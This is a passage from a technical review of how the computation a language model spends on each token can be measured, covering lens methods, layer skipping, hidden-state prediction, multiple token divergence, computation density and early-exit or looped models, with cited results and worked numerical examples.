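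Ali and colleagues then tested whether the two kinds of layer affect the model's answers. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and took the most likely letter from A to D as the model's answer. For each question, they found the layers where entropy rose or fell the most and skipped them by setting their contribution to the residual stream to zero. They compared this with skipping randomly chosen layers, removing between 10 and 50 percent of the network.

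In the Llama models, skipping the single layer with the largest entropy rise reduced accuracy to chance. Skipping layers with large rises did more damage than skipping layers with large falls in three of the four Gemma models, but the opposite was true in the instruction-tuned Gemma2-2B. The location of these layers could explain part of the result. The Llama models' entropy rises after a low start, so the largest rise may often be near the start of the network, and Csordás and colleagues cite earlier work in which models tolerated skipping most layers but not the first and last ones. Comparing against randomly chosen layers does not control for location. The test shows that layers with large entropy changes can be important, but it does not provide a way to calculate how much work each token takes from its entropy profile.

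### Would a better lens help?

DTR and Entropy-Lens both use the logit lens, so both can count a prediction as unfinished when the lens simply can't read the early state. The obvious remedy is the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues, which converts each layer's vector h to Ah + b, using that layer's own matrix A and vector b. Training adjusts A and b to bring each layer's distribution as close as possible to the final layer's, without changing the model. Training a full set takes less than an hour on eight graphics processors. Corrections learned on a base model also transferred well to a version trained for chat.

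The choice of lens can change which examples look hard. Belrose and colleagues assumed that harder questions take longer to learn, so they compared prediction depth with the point in training after which a model's answer to a question stopped changing. With the tuned lens, the two measures correlated positively on all 11 tasks, with coefficients from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens, the correlation was negative on two tasks. On one of them, which involves recognising paraphrased questions, the coefficient was −0.34, compared with 0.59 with the tuned lens.

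They also tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model. They erased individual directions from the internal state of a small Pythia model and measured how much the lens's output and the model's output changed. Directions that had a larger effect on the lens's output generally had a larger effect on the model's too, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This makes it less likely that the lens bases its predictions on information the model does not use.

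*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* used the tuned lens and found a pattern similar to the one in the plot for GPT-OSS-120B. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first became the top candidate at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. The study also followed multi-token names, such as "New York City", in questions that the models answered correctly. In Pythia, the first token of three-token names reached the top at around layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12, as the earlier tokens in a name leave few options for the later ones.

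Common words have an advantage in this comparison, though. At Pythia's first layer, the top candidate was one of the ten most frequent tokens in more than 75 percent of cases. Later layers replaced about 80 percent of these guesses, and the rest matched the final prediction. A word that settles early may therefore be easy to predict from its context, or it may only be common. But the logit lens greatly underestimates the probability of frequent tokens in early layers. If it does the same in GPT-OSS-120B, this bias would make words such as "and" and "is" appear to settle later, so it can't explain why they settled early there.

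Using the tuned lens instead of the logit lens in DTR would therefore remove one distortion but require new settings. The tuned lens is trained to approximate the final distribution, so tokens would generally reach a divergence of 0.5 at earlier layers, and fewer would settle in the last 15 percent of the network.

### What the late layers do

Even if a lens reads every layer correctly, a prediction that settles late shows deep thinking only if the late layers do work that counts as deep thinking. Csordás and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they do. They skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B while it processed school-level mathematics problems, and measured how much the contributions of all later layers changed. Those contributions changed considerably when the skipped layer was in the first half of the network and much less when it was in the second half, although the effect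 on the output at the current position was about as strong in both cases.

The late layers therefore seem to adjust the output in important ways, but largely without building on one another's results. The logit lens prediction also began to approach the final prediction around the middle of the network. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network mainly refines the distribution for the current token.

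"Refining" can cover large changes. Under DTR's threshold, a prediction that settles in the last layers has moved from giving a certain token a probability below 0.29 to giving it nearly all the probability. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* also found that on MMLU questions, the letters A to D became the leading candidates by the middle layers, while the choice among them changed repeatedly in the later ones. A causal test supports this division. The researchers took the model's internal state from a question about whether a text was positive or negative and inserted it, at the same layer, while the model was answering an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a late one. So the late layers have some effect on which answer is chosen, even if they rarely add new intermediate steps.

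Layers that substantially change the output are part of a token's effective computation, and DTR may identify tokens for which the last layers matter more. It does not show that the model carried out a longer chain of operations for those tokens.

Csordás and colleagues tested whether models use more of their depth when a problem is harder. They calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. The score did not increase with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine, but they used only 20 examples per level. The result also seems to depend on training, because small models they trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more depth for later steps of a calculation.

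Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, compared general models with versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which write much longer traces. They defined effective depth in several ways. One is the layer at which the KL divergence between the logit lens prediction and the final prediction falls below half its maximum. Another is the layer at which the network switches from mostly erasing information in the residual stream to mostly strengthening it. The table gives results for two 64-layer models, as a percentage of total depth. In HellaSwag, the easiest test, the model chooses the most plausible ending to a short description.

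| Model and definition | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, divergence halved | 95 | 91 | 94 |
| R1-Distill-32B, divergence halved | 92 | 88 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, erasing to strengthening | 69 | 73 | 73 |
| R1-Distill-32B, erasing to strengthening | 67 | 67 | 73 |

Neither harder problems nor training on long traces consistently changed effective depth. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models improve by working through longer texts, without using more of the network for each token. But the two definitions of effective depth give results about 20 points apart for the same model, and the logit lens measures can be erratic, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. For the smallest distilled model, which has 28 layers, the divergence measure gave an effective depth of 20 on HellaSwag, 24 on AIME and 1 on GSM8K.

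These findings do not directly contradict those for individual tokens. Hard and easy problems both contain many function words and routine continuations, so a single value for a whole test can stay the same even if the predictions for a few tokens settle in much later layers. The depth score of Csordás and colleagues also tracks each layer's effect on later tokens, while DTR tracks the prediction at the current position.

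Their results for later tokens also show that DTR can miss stored work, whose results later positions use. Skipping layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, apart from a few at the very top, had almost no effect on the tokens that followed, so stored work must take place mostly in the first half. The model could do a lot of stored work at a position where the next token is easy and settles at layer 3, and DTR would count that token as shallow.

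## Can a shallow predictor show which tokens take more work?

The deep-thinking ratio depends on a lens that may misread the early layers. Researchers can avoid the lens by testing whether a much smaller module can match the full model's prediction at a given token. If it can, the full model probably did little work there that a shortcut couldn't replace. If the two predictions differ widely, the full model's prediction may have required its depth.

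### High loss without hard work

The loss, which is the average surprisal of a text's tokens under the model's predictions, would be a simpler measure of difficulty, but it fails on random text. Suppose a program draws each token at random from 16 equally likely ones. The best possible prediction gives each of them a probability of 1/16 at every position, so no model can get the loss below 4 bits per token. But this prediction takes almost no computation, because the earlier text doesn't help and the same distribution is right every time. Entropy has the same problem, since it is also 4 bits at every token.

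Low loss is just as ambiguous. A model can have low loss on a software licence because it has memorised the text, or on the result of a multiplication because it has computed the answer. An average loss of 2 bits per token might come from text with an intricate structure, or from text that alternates between one fixed token and a random choice among 16.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) formalize this distinction in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They divide the information in a dataset into what an observer with limited computing power cannot predict and the structure it can learn, which they call epiplexity. A configuration file full of randomly generated keys contains a lot of unpredictable information but almost no structure, while an algorithm's code contains much more structure. The division depends on the observer. A strong pseudorandom number generator follows a fixed program, but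 without its secret starting value, no observer with realistic computing power can distinguish its output from random numbers. A language model would have high loss on that output and no practical way to reduce it. However, epiplexity describes what a model can learn from a whole dataset, so it does not measure the work at a single token.

### Predicting the next internal state

Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, measure how predictable a model's internal states are, instead of how predictable the text is. A hidden state is the vector at one position between two layers. Their measure, PHi loss (short for "prediction of hidden states"), requires an extra layer partway through the network, which does three things at each token t:

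1. An encoder converts the hidden state hₜ into a probability distribution over possible codes, and the layer draws a code zₜ from it.
2. A decoder turns the code back into a hidden state and passes it to the remaining layers, which no longer receive the original.
3. A small predictor, called the prior, gives its own distribution for zₜ using only the earlier codes.

PHi loss is the KL divergence between the two distributions:

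PHi(t) = D(q(zₜ | hₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁))

Suppose the code is a single number and the prior and the encoder's distribution are both bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. If their centres are a distance d apart, the divergence is d²/2 nats. With the prior centred at 0, the divergence is 0.005 nats if the encoder's distribution is centred at 0.1, and 2 nats if it is centred at 2.

Training minimises the sum of the next-token loss and the PHi loss. Encoding information that the prior did not predict increases the PHi loss, so the encoder learns to keep such information only if it improves later predictions enough to offset the increase. PHi loss should therefore be low on random text. The prior cannot predict a random token, but the token also doesn't help predict the rest of the text, so the encoder can leave it out of the code.

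Herrmann and colleagues tested this with artificial languages, each defined by a finite automaton, which is a diagram of states joined by arrows labelled with tokens. A program generates text by starting at a random state, following a randomly chosen arrow, writing its label and repeating. The researchers trained small networks on four kinds of sequence: memorised sequences, text from ten automata used throughout training, text from new automata, and random tokens. Only the new automata require the network to work out an unfamiliar structure from the examples in front of it. Next-token loss was lowest for the memorised sequences and highest for random tokens, with the new automata in between. PHi loss was high only for the new automata, both in a transformer and in an LSTM, an older type of network.

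They then compared PHi loss with the complexity of each language, which they defined as the number of bits needed to write down its automaton. With n states, m arrows and v different tokens, the arrows take

m · (2 log n + log v)

bits, because each arrow needs a starting state, an end state and a label. Specifying which v tokens the language uses takes some additional bits. With four states, eight arrows and four tokens, the arrows take 48 bits. With 12 states, 48 arrows and 18 tokens, the largest size in these experiments, they take 544. More complex languages also tend to have higher next-token loss, so the researchers controlled for it. The remaining correlation between PHi loss and complexity was 0.37.

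PHi loss is harder to interpret at individual tokens. If it counted only new information about the language, we would expect it to fall as the network infers the automaton, but in the printed examples it was higher in the later parts of the sequences. Copying also raises PHi loss. When a random sequence appears twice, its tokens become useful for predicting the second copy, so they have to pass through the code. In the transformer, copied tokens formed a distinct group with low next-token loss but fairly high PHi loss, even though copying involves little hard computation.

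The results also depend on where the extra layer goes. Herrmann and colleagues kept the weights of Llama 3.2 3B fixed and tried the layer at 14 depths. In the early layers, the code lost so much information that PHi loss was very low and the model's predictions became much worse. After layers 18 to 24, PHi loss was higher for unfamiliar literature and private Python code than for shuffled words, well-known software licences and routine tasks such as writing the numbers from 1 to 50 in Spanish. Next-token loss did not separate the two groups. But they focused on these layers partly because the tasks differed most there, so this is weaker evidence than the results with artificial languages.

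### Comparing two predictions of the next token

Later in 2025, in *Multiple Token Divergence*, Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues proposed a measure that leaves the main network unchanged. Some models have a small extra module, called a multi-token prediction head, that predicts tokens further ahead and can speed up text generation. Multiple token divergence (MTD) compares this head's prediction with the full model's.

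After token xₜ, the full model runs all its layers and produces its next-token distribution, π. The head takes a shortcut. It receives the full model's final hidden state from one position earlier, hₜ₋₁, and the embedding of xₜ, and typically processes them with a single transformer layer. It then uses the model's own output matrix to produce a distribution for the same next token:

MTD(t) = D(π ‖ π_head)

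The table shows some made-up cases with two candidate tokens.

| Full model | Head | Entropy of full model | MTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.08 bits | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.99, 0.01 | 1 bit | 2.33 bits |

The first row could be the choice between "begin" and "start". Entropy is high, but MTD is zero because the head and the full model both give the two words equal probability. The third row could be a digit that the full model can work out but the head can't. The fourth could be a digit that both can copy from earlier in the text. Entropy is the same for both digits, but MTD differs. In the last row, the head puts almost all its probability on one token and the full model doesn't, perhaps because the obvious continuation has a problem that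 only the full model detects.

When the full model writes text at a temperature of 1, the head's average surprisal equals the full model's entropy plus MTD, as it would for any text drawn from a different distribution. On the random text with 16 equally likely tokens, a trained head should predict the same even distribution as the full model, so its loss is 4 bits of entropy and MTD is zero.

The head does only shallow processing on the newest token, but it receives the full model's results from earlier positions. If the model has worked something out in advance, the head may be able to use it, so MTD can be low at the token where the model uses the result. MTD can also be low at the earlier token where the model computes and stores that result. In the sine task described earlier, a head could predict that the model will repeat the current number, so MTD would be zero even though the model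 also computes and stores the number's sine. PHi loss could register the stored sine because it passes through the code, but it would also register a plain copy of the number.

### Why the head needs the newest token

The full model and the head may differ because the full model did more computation or because it received a token that the head did not. Giving the head the newest token removes the second cause.

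In a simple language, "A" is always followed by "B" or "C", and "D" by "E" or "F". After "A", a full model that has learned the language well gives "B" and "C" a probability of 0.5 each. If the head's input doesn't show whether the newest token is "A" or "D", the head has to divide its probability equally among all four continuations, and MTD is 1 bit. This would happen repeatedly in a text, even though looking up the two possible continuations is trivial. Once the head's input includes the "A", it can make the same prediction as the full model, and MTD falls to zero.

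Herrmann and colleagues tested heads with and without access to the newest token in small transformers trained on the four kinds of sequence from the PHi experiments and on copying, in which random subsequences appear twice. With access, average MTD was high for unknown languages and low for the other four tasks, including random tokens and copying. Without it, MTD was also high for the known languages. To predict text from one of ten familiar automata, a model mainly has to identify the automaton, which takes only about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) for the whole sequence.

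The same difference appeared within the unknown languages. After controlling for next-token loss, the correlation between MTD and language complexity was 0.524 (confidence interval 0.480 to 0.565) when the head had access to the newest token. MTD therefore accounts for about 27 percent of the variation in complexity that the loss leaves unexplained. Without that access, the correlation was negative. By contrast, giving PHi loss's prior the newest token did not make PHi loss better at separating the unknown languages from the other tasks.

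This is good evidence that MTD measures something that the loss doesn't, because the researchers knew which task required the network to infer a new structure and how complex that structure was. But the number of bits needed to describe an automaton indicates how much a model has to learn about it, which may differ from how many operations the model uses to predict the next token. The correlation also compares averages over whole sequences. Herrmann and colleagues found a similar pattern among individual tokens with similar loss, but they still scored complexity for the whole language, so every token in a sequence had the same score.

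### How the head affects the result

MTD measures effort relative to a particular head. If the head were as capable as the full model, MTD would be close to zero everywhere. If the head always gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability, MTD would be the maximum possible entropy minus the entropy of the full model's prediction. It would then contain no information beyond entropy and would be highest for the tokens the model is most certain about, even if they were easy.

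Herrmann and colleagues computed MTD for two language models, each with seven billion parameters. Xiaomi's MiMo comes with a suitable head. For Mistral, they trained heads with one, two and three transformer layers, which took 9 to 11 hours each on a consumer graphics card. The table gives average losses and MTD, presumably in nats. The two models' losses are not directly comparable because the models split text into tokens differently.

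| Head | Full model's loss | Head's loss | Difference | MTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo, built in | 1.345 | 1.425 | 0.080 | 0.469 |
| Mistral, one layer | 0.943 | 1.298 | 0.355 | 0.553 |
| Mistral, two layers | 0.943 | 1.217 | 0.274 | 0.476 |
| Mistral, three layers | 0.943 | 1.178 | 0.235 | 0.429 |

Increasing the head from one layer to three reduced Mistral's MTD by 22 percent, even though the model was unchanged. An MTD of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the head. Comparisons between texts may depend less on the head, since its size made little difference to the results on mathematics problems, which a later section covers.

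The last two columns would be about equal if the text followed the full model's own predictions. In MiMo, the predictions of the full model and the head differed by 0.469 nats on average, but the full model predicted the text only 0.08 nats better, so most of the difference did not help it predict this text. Some of the difference may be in confidence. For example, if the head gives two tokens probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and the full model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, MTD is 0.21 bits. Both models rank the same token first, and the deeper layers may only have made the prediction less confident.

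KL divergence can also give a lot of weight to unlikely tokens, which is why Kervadec and colleagues avoided it in their work on computation density. If the full model gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the head gives it one in a million, and both give the rest to the same other token, MTD is 0.12 bits. That is about four times the MTD when the full model gives two tokens 0.6 and 0.4 and the head gives them 0.5 each, even though only 1 percent of the probability has moved in the first case and 10 percent in the second.

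Herrmann and colleagues point out another limit: a simple pattern can look like effort if it exceeds the head's capacity. For example, the full model may recall a memorised rare name without a long chain of operations, while a head with one layer may have no room to store it. Research on separate small and large models suggests that this matters in practice. *R2R* (2025), which describes a method for switching between a small and a large model while generating text, reports that rare tokens are more likely to make the models' outputs diverge, probably because the small model's limited capacity makes it worse at them.

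### Writing more of what the head does not expect

MTD can also guide token sampling. Divergence Steering, a method from Herrmann and colleagues, shifts the full model's distribution towards or away from the head's prediction. The shift is set by a parameter α, where 0 leaves the distribution unchanged, 1 replaces it with the head's, and negative values move it away from the head's. Suppose the full model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the head gives them 0.9 and 0.1. At α = −0.1, the second token's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.55.

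In a creative writing test, another language model gave MiMo's stories their best overall score at α = −0.1, so steering slightly away from the head's predictions seems to have helped. But negative values also tended to make the prose more overwrought, and preliminary tests on reasoning showed no clear improvement. In small artificial tasks that rewarded valid and original answers, steering towards the head's predictions improved results on some tasks, and steering away improved results on others. Steering changes only which tokens the program writes, so a better story doesn't show that the model computed more.

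### Using a separate small model

Du and colleagues use a whole small model as the predictor, and count a token as easy if the small model's top choice is the token in the reference answer. This handles synonyms worse than MTD does. If both models give "begin" and "start" equal probability, but the reference answer contains "begin" and the small model happens to rank "start" first, the token counts as too hard for the small model, even though MTD would be zero. A token also counts as easy if the small model gives it a probability of 0.4 and every other token less, even if the large model gives it a probability close to 1.

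Their study tests whether hard tokens are hard in general or only for a particular predictor, which a single head cannot show. For each word, they recorded the smallest model in each of three families (Qwen2.5, OLMo-2 and Falcon3) that could reproduce it. After controlling for surprisal and position in the text, the rank correlations between families were 0.32 to 0.40 on text written by a Qwen model and 0.42 to 0.48 on text written by a Llama model. The need for a larger model therefore depends partly on the word and its context, although the agreement is only moderate and some of it may come from overlapping training data. It is also unclear what makes these words difficult, since word length, frequency, position and the presence of digits or operators together explained only about 3 percent of the variation. Words with digits were slightly easier than average.

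Easy tokens are also easy only when the text before them is correct. Du and colleagues had a model with half a billion parameters write part of an answer before the 72-billion-parameter model continued. Handing over a single token made no measurable difference to accuracy, but handing over 64 tokens reduced it by 9.4 percentage points. Even if the small model got 95 percent of tokens right and its errors were independent, it would get 64 in a row right less than 4 percent of the time. Similarly, a long stretch of low MTD does not mean that the head could have written the passage alone, because the head receives a fresh hidden state from the full model at every step.

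## Does entropy track the computation a token needs?

In the most direct test so far, entropy only weakly tracked the computation a token needs. Kervadec and colleagues estimated how much of a network is needed to reproduce its output, and compared this with the entropy of the output. Across ten models, the correlation averaged 0.22. Some other models actually run more layers or steps for some tokens than for others, but in those models the link with entropy depends heavily on the rule for stopping.

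### Building a network from its strongest connections

The method works backwards through the graph of a pass through the model, starting at the last token's final state, which the model uses to compute its prediction. Each connection into a state carries a vector, and the method scores the connection by the size of its vector as a share of the total size of all vectors entering that state. It adds the available connection with the highest score to a subgraph, and the connections into the state at the other end then become available too. It repeats this until the subgraph reaches a set size. The model then runs with all other connections set to zero.

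The error of a subgraph is the *total variation distance* between its next-token distribution, P̂, and that of the full model, P:

TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − P̂(x)|

This distance is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the full model gives "begin" and "start" 0.5 each and the subgraph gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the distance is 0.4. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no tokens in common.

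Kervadec and colleagues measured the error at 26 sizes, from 0.001 to 80 percent of the graph. Their *computation density* is the area under the curve of error against size:

C = ½ Σ (sₖ − sₖ₋₁)(εₖ + εₖ₋₁)

where sₖ is the size of a subgraph as a fraction of the whole graph and εₖ is its error. If even tiny subgraphs reproduce the output, density is close to 0. If the error falls in a straight line from 1 for an empty subgraph to 0 for the full graph, density is 0.5.

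The paper describes the curve as plotted against the logarithm of size, but its formula uses plain size, and the two can rank tokens differently. Suppose one token's error is 0.9 until the subgraph reaches 0.1 percent of the graph, and zero after that, while another token's error is 0.1 at every size short of the full graph. With plain size, the areas under the curves are 0.0009 and 0.1, so the second token is far denser. On a logarithmic scale that starts at 0.001 percent and counts in powers of ten, the areas are 1.8 and 0.5, so the first token is denser. If the paper used the formula as printed, the first 1 percent of the graph can add at most 0.01 to the score, and density depends almost entirely on how slowly the error remaining after that point disappears.

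### A small core and a long refinement

Kervadec and colleagues tested models with 7 to 15 billion parameters on 5,000 Wikipedia passages averaging about 40 words. In every model, the error fell steeply as the subgraph grew from 0.01 to 1 percent of the graph. A subgraph of about 0.1 percent was enough to recover the most likely token, and they call it the *minimal core*. About 80 percent of its connections came from the initial and early-middle layers. Only half were attention connections, although these make up more than 99 percent of the full graph. The core varied little between passages. In Qwen3-14B, the most frequently used fifth of the components supplied 80 percent of the core's connections.

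A subgraph with 1 percent of the full graph's connections reproduced the top 40 to 60 percent of the probability. Reproducing more required about ten times as many connections, mostly from later layers and increasingly from attention. This fits the finding by Csordás and colleagues that the second half of a network mainly refines the distribution for the current token.

Kervadec and colleagues also did the reverse. They removed the selected attention and feed-forward connections and kept everything else. Removing up to 0.01 percent of the graph had little effect, but beyond that the error soon became very large. The search therefore finds connections that the model relies on.

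### A weak correlation with entropy

Density tended to be higher when the output had higher entropy. The rank correlation averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.04 to 0.37 across models. A linear fit between the two rankings would explain about 5 percent of the variation at the average correlation, and only about 14 percent at the highest.

Word frequency was a better predictor of density, which was lower when the most likely next token was common, with correlations from −0.22 to −0.45. Kervadec and colleagues conclude that small subgraphs are enough to encode superficial statistics such as frequency. But if a heavily reduced network simply defaults to common words, a small subgraph will be enough to reproduce them even if the full network used more computation to predict them.

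The models' densities on the same passages were also correlated, with correlations between models ranging from 0.26 to 0.71 and averaging 0.52. A model's density on a passage is therefore easier to predict from another model's density than from its own entropy. Noise in the density measure is unlikely to be the only reason for its weak link with entropy, since two noisy measures would not correlate this well. Some of the correlation between models could come from simple properties of the passages, such as length, that affect density in all of them.

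### Are broad distributions just harder to match?

Even this weak correlation may come partly from how the method measures error. Suppose a subgraph gets the difference between two candidates' scores wrong by 1 before softmax. If the full model gives each candidate a probability of 0.5, the subgraph gives 0.73 and 0.27, an error of 0.23. If the full model gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the subgraph gives at worst 0.973 and 0.027, an error of less than 0.02. The same error in the scores therefore changes the probabilities about 14 times as much when the full model splits them evenly.

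A subgraph also has to match more tokens when the distribution is broad. If one token has 99 percent of the probability, a subgraph that recovers this token has reproduced almost the whole distribution, but if the probability is spread over a hundred tokens, the subgraph needs to get many of them roughly right. We would therefore expect high-entropy outputs to have a longer refinement phase, as Kervadec and colleagues found, even if the model did nothing more difficult for those outputs.

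Confident predictions can also start with a larger error, which pushes the correlation in the other direction. As with the deep-thinking ratio, this is because an undecided early guess is further from a confident prediction than from a broad one. But this mainly affects the smallest subgraphs, which have almost no weight in the printed formula, so the net effect probably favours a positive correlation with entropy. Kervadec and colleagues do not test for this. One could do so by comparing tokens with the same entropy, or by measuring the error in the scores instead of the probabilities.

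The extra connections are still effective computation in one sense, because the model needs them to produce its full distribution. A program that samples tokens needs more of that distribution than one that always takes the most likely token, for which the core is enough. A dense token doesn't have to involve a long chain of operations in either case.

The choice of text also limits the result. The passages are short and encyclopaedic, and each ends with a complete word or a punctuation mark, so the models never had to finish a partial word. Word endings are among the lowest-entropy tokens in reasoning traces, and leaving them out narrows the range of entropies, which usually weakens a correlation. The correlation could therefore be stronger in a trace that mixes near-certain tokens with a few uncertain ones, but these passages can't show whether it is.

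### Why the same team first called computation dense

In *Sparse or Dense?*, their preprint from a few months earlier, Kervadec and colleagues tested 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters on passages of about 20 words. The error fell roughly in a straight line as the subgraph grew, with no steep drop at the start, so they called computation dense.

The main change was in the search. The earlier version applied one size threshold to the whole network, which probably favours the later layers, because vectors in a transformer tend to grow with depth. Suppose an early state receives vectors of size 3 and 1, and a late state vectors of size 300, 20 and 10. A threshold of 5 keeps all three late connections and neither of the early ones. The newer search scores each vector by its share of the total size its state receives, so the early vector of size 3 scores 0.75 and the late one of size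 20 only 0.06. Since the minimal core lies mostly in the early layers, a search that discards early connections would need a much larger subgraph to include it. The newer version also sets the subgraph's size directly, which allows closer sampling of very small subgraphs.

The comparisons between inputs changed much less. In the earlier study, density correlated with entropy at 0.06 to 0.28 (a linear correlation this time), the models agreed at 0.48 on average, and processing rarer words again used more of the network. These relative results therefore seem more reliable than any estimate of what fraction of a network is in use. One of the densest passages, with a score of 0.8, stops after "Then" at the start of a new sentence, where many continuations are possible.

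The earlier study also had five models continue 660 openings from novels, news and Wikipedia by 30 tokens each. Density fell as the text grew longer in three models and stayed fairly level in the other two. In all five, the first words after the opening were denser than average. Kervadec and colleagues suspect that human-written text takes more processing because it is less familiar to a model than its own output. They did not repeat the comparison with entropy on these continuations.

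### Stopping when the model is confident

A density score estimates how much computation a network could have skipped. Early-exit models actually skip it, so their nominal computation varies from token to token, unlike a standard transformer's. *Depth-Adaptive Transformer* (2019) attached an output classifier to each block of layers. One of its rules stops at the first block where the most likely token's probability exceeds a threshold. CALM (Schuster et al., 2022) can use the same rule. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) reports that CALM can also stop when the internal state has nearly stopped changing, or when a small trained classifier classifies the token as finished.

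The confidence rule guarantees a link between entropy and computation. The table shows made-up probabilities for two tokens in a model with four steps. The confidence rule stops once the top probability exceeds 0.9. The other rule stops once the KL divergence between two successive predictions is below 0.01 bits.

| Probability after each step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Confidence rule | Convergence rule |
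|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "begin" (the rest goes to "start") | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Runs all 4 steps | Stops after step 2 |
| The right digit (the rest goes to a wrong one) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.99 | Stops after step 3 | Runs all 4 steps |

Under the confidence rule, the model uses the most computation when choosing between two synonyms. Nothing changes after the first step, but the model continues because more steps can't make it certain of one of two equally good words. Plotting entropy against steps would then show a strong correlation, but the rule itself would have produced it. The convergence rule gives the opposite order.

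Stopping early also affects later tokens, because a token that stops at layer 10 leaves no keys and values in higher layers for them to attend to. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (Logan, 2026) describes how CALM fills this gap by copying the last computed state upwards. But the stopping rule depends only on the prediction at the current position, so it can end computation that later tokens would have used.

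### Stopping when the prediction stops changing

Recurrent-depth or *looped* models apply the same block of layers repeatedly, so a program can choose the number of steps at run time. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), the model stops working on a token when the KL divergence between two successive predictions falls below 0.0005. On MMLU, it took an average of 3.5 more steps for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics. If the number of steps measured how much reasoning a subject demands, we would probably expect the reverse.

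The convergence rule is less circular than the confidence rule, but it also tends to give uncertain tokens more steps, because the same change in scores produces a larger divergence when the next token is uncertain. Suppose one more step changes the difference between two candidates' scores by 0.1. If each candidate has a probability of 0.5, the divergence is about 0.00125 nats, and the model continues. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, it is about 0.00005 nats, and the model stops.

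Logan measured convergence in a small looped model with 57 million parameters, which he trained on educational web pages with an average of eight loops. The typical token converged by the sixth loop, but 10 percent of tokens were still changing at the eighth. He then stopped looping on each token once its prediction converged, and compared different kinds of token. Spaces took 3.58 loops on average, numerals 3.81, punctuation 4.16 and words 4.25. In an even smaller model trained on simple children's stories, numerals took the most loops.

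Logan's explanation is that the stories contain simple, recurring arithmetic, while numbers on web pages are often isolated facts that more loops don't make easier to predict. If so, a number on a web page could have high entropy but use few steps, because it is hard to predict and more computation wouldn't help. He did not compare entropy with steps directly, and these results come from one training run of the larger model.

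Varying the number of loops from token to token also helped only a little. The convergence rule reached a loss of 3.192 nats with an average of five loops per token, compared with 3.199 when every token had exactly five and 3.189 when every token had eight. The advantage was larger at an average of three loops, where the loss was 3.231, compared with 3.272 when every token had exactly three. Tokens in this model evidently need different numbers of loops, but the differences matter mainly when the average number of loops is small.

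### Learning when to stop

Other looped models learn a gate that decides when to stop. In Ouro, the gate reads the internal state after each loop t and gives a probability λₜ of stopping there. The probability of having stopped by loop t is

Fₜ = 1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₜ)

and the model exits at the first loop where this reaches a threshold. If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 after the first three loops, F is 0.2, 0.6 and 0.84. With a threshold of 0.5, the exit comes at the second loop, and with 0.8, at the third. Ouro's training also includes an entropy term, but as *CHASE* (2026) explains for the same kind of gate, this is the entropy of the distribution over exit steps. It keeps the gate from always choosing the same depth and has nothing to do with uncertainty about the next token.

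Pagadala examined Ouro's released code and found that it runs every loop for every token and uses the gate only to select which loop's state becomes the prediction. The nominal computation is therefore the same for all tokens, so a token's exit step is not a reliable count of the computation it received.

Most of the loops also run after the top candidate is fixed. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) reports that in Ouro and two other models, the top candidate for 76 to 89 percent of answer tokens was final after one iteration. Between 73 and 88 percent of the total change in the distribution came after that candidate was fixed, and the gap between the top two candidates kept growing. Ouro's gate stopped the loop several iterations after the top candidate was fixed, and the gate of another model, LoopUS, stopped it 16.6 iterations after. This resembles the results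 on density, where computing the most likely token takes a small part of the network and computing the rest of the distribution takes much more.

What a gate learns depends on its training. The gate in *Practice Makes Fluent* (2026) weighs agreement with the last loop's prediction against the compute that further loops use, which favors continuing where later loops would change the prediction. *LoopRPT* (2026) trains a looped model mainly on tokens for which a teacher model has high entropy. If such a model then used more steps on high-entropy tokens, this training could be the reason.

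A better test of entropy is whether it predicts when further steps would make no difference. Pagadala cites results by Popescu and colleagues, who used simple measures of Ouro's predictions after each loop to decide when to stop in multiple-choice tests. Several of these measures, including entropy and the top probability, often matched or beat the learned gate. Low entropy is therefore some evidence that the answer has settled, but stopping early can still give a wrong answer where the full four loops would have given the right one.

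Pagadala trained a probe on nine inputs, including two entropies, to predict whether an answer would still change. The probe was not shown to work better than the divergence between loops, which needs no training. He aimed to lose at most 1 percentage point of accuracy, but on Social IQa, a test about social situations that he had not used in development, the probe stopped too soon and lost 3.26 points. Whether the probe or Ouro's gate saved more computation depended on the rule for choosing their thresholds.

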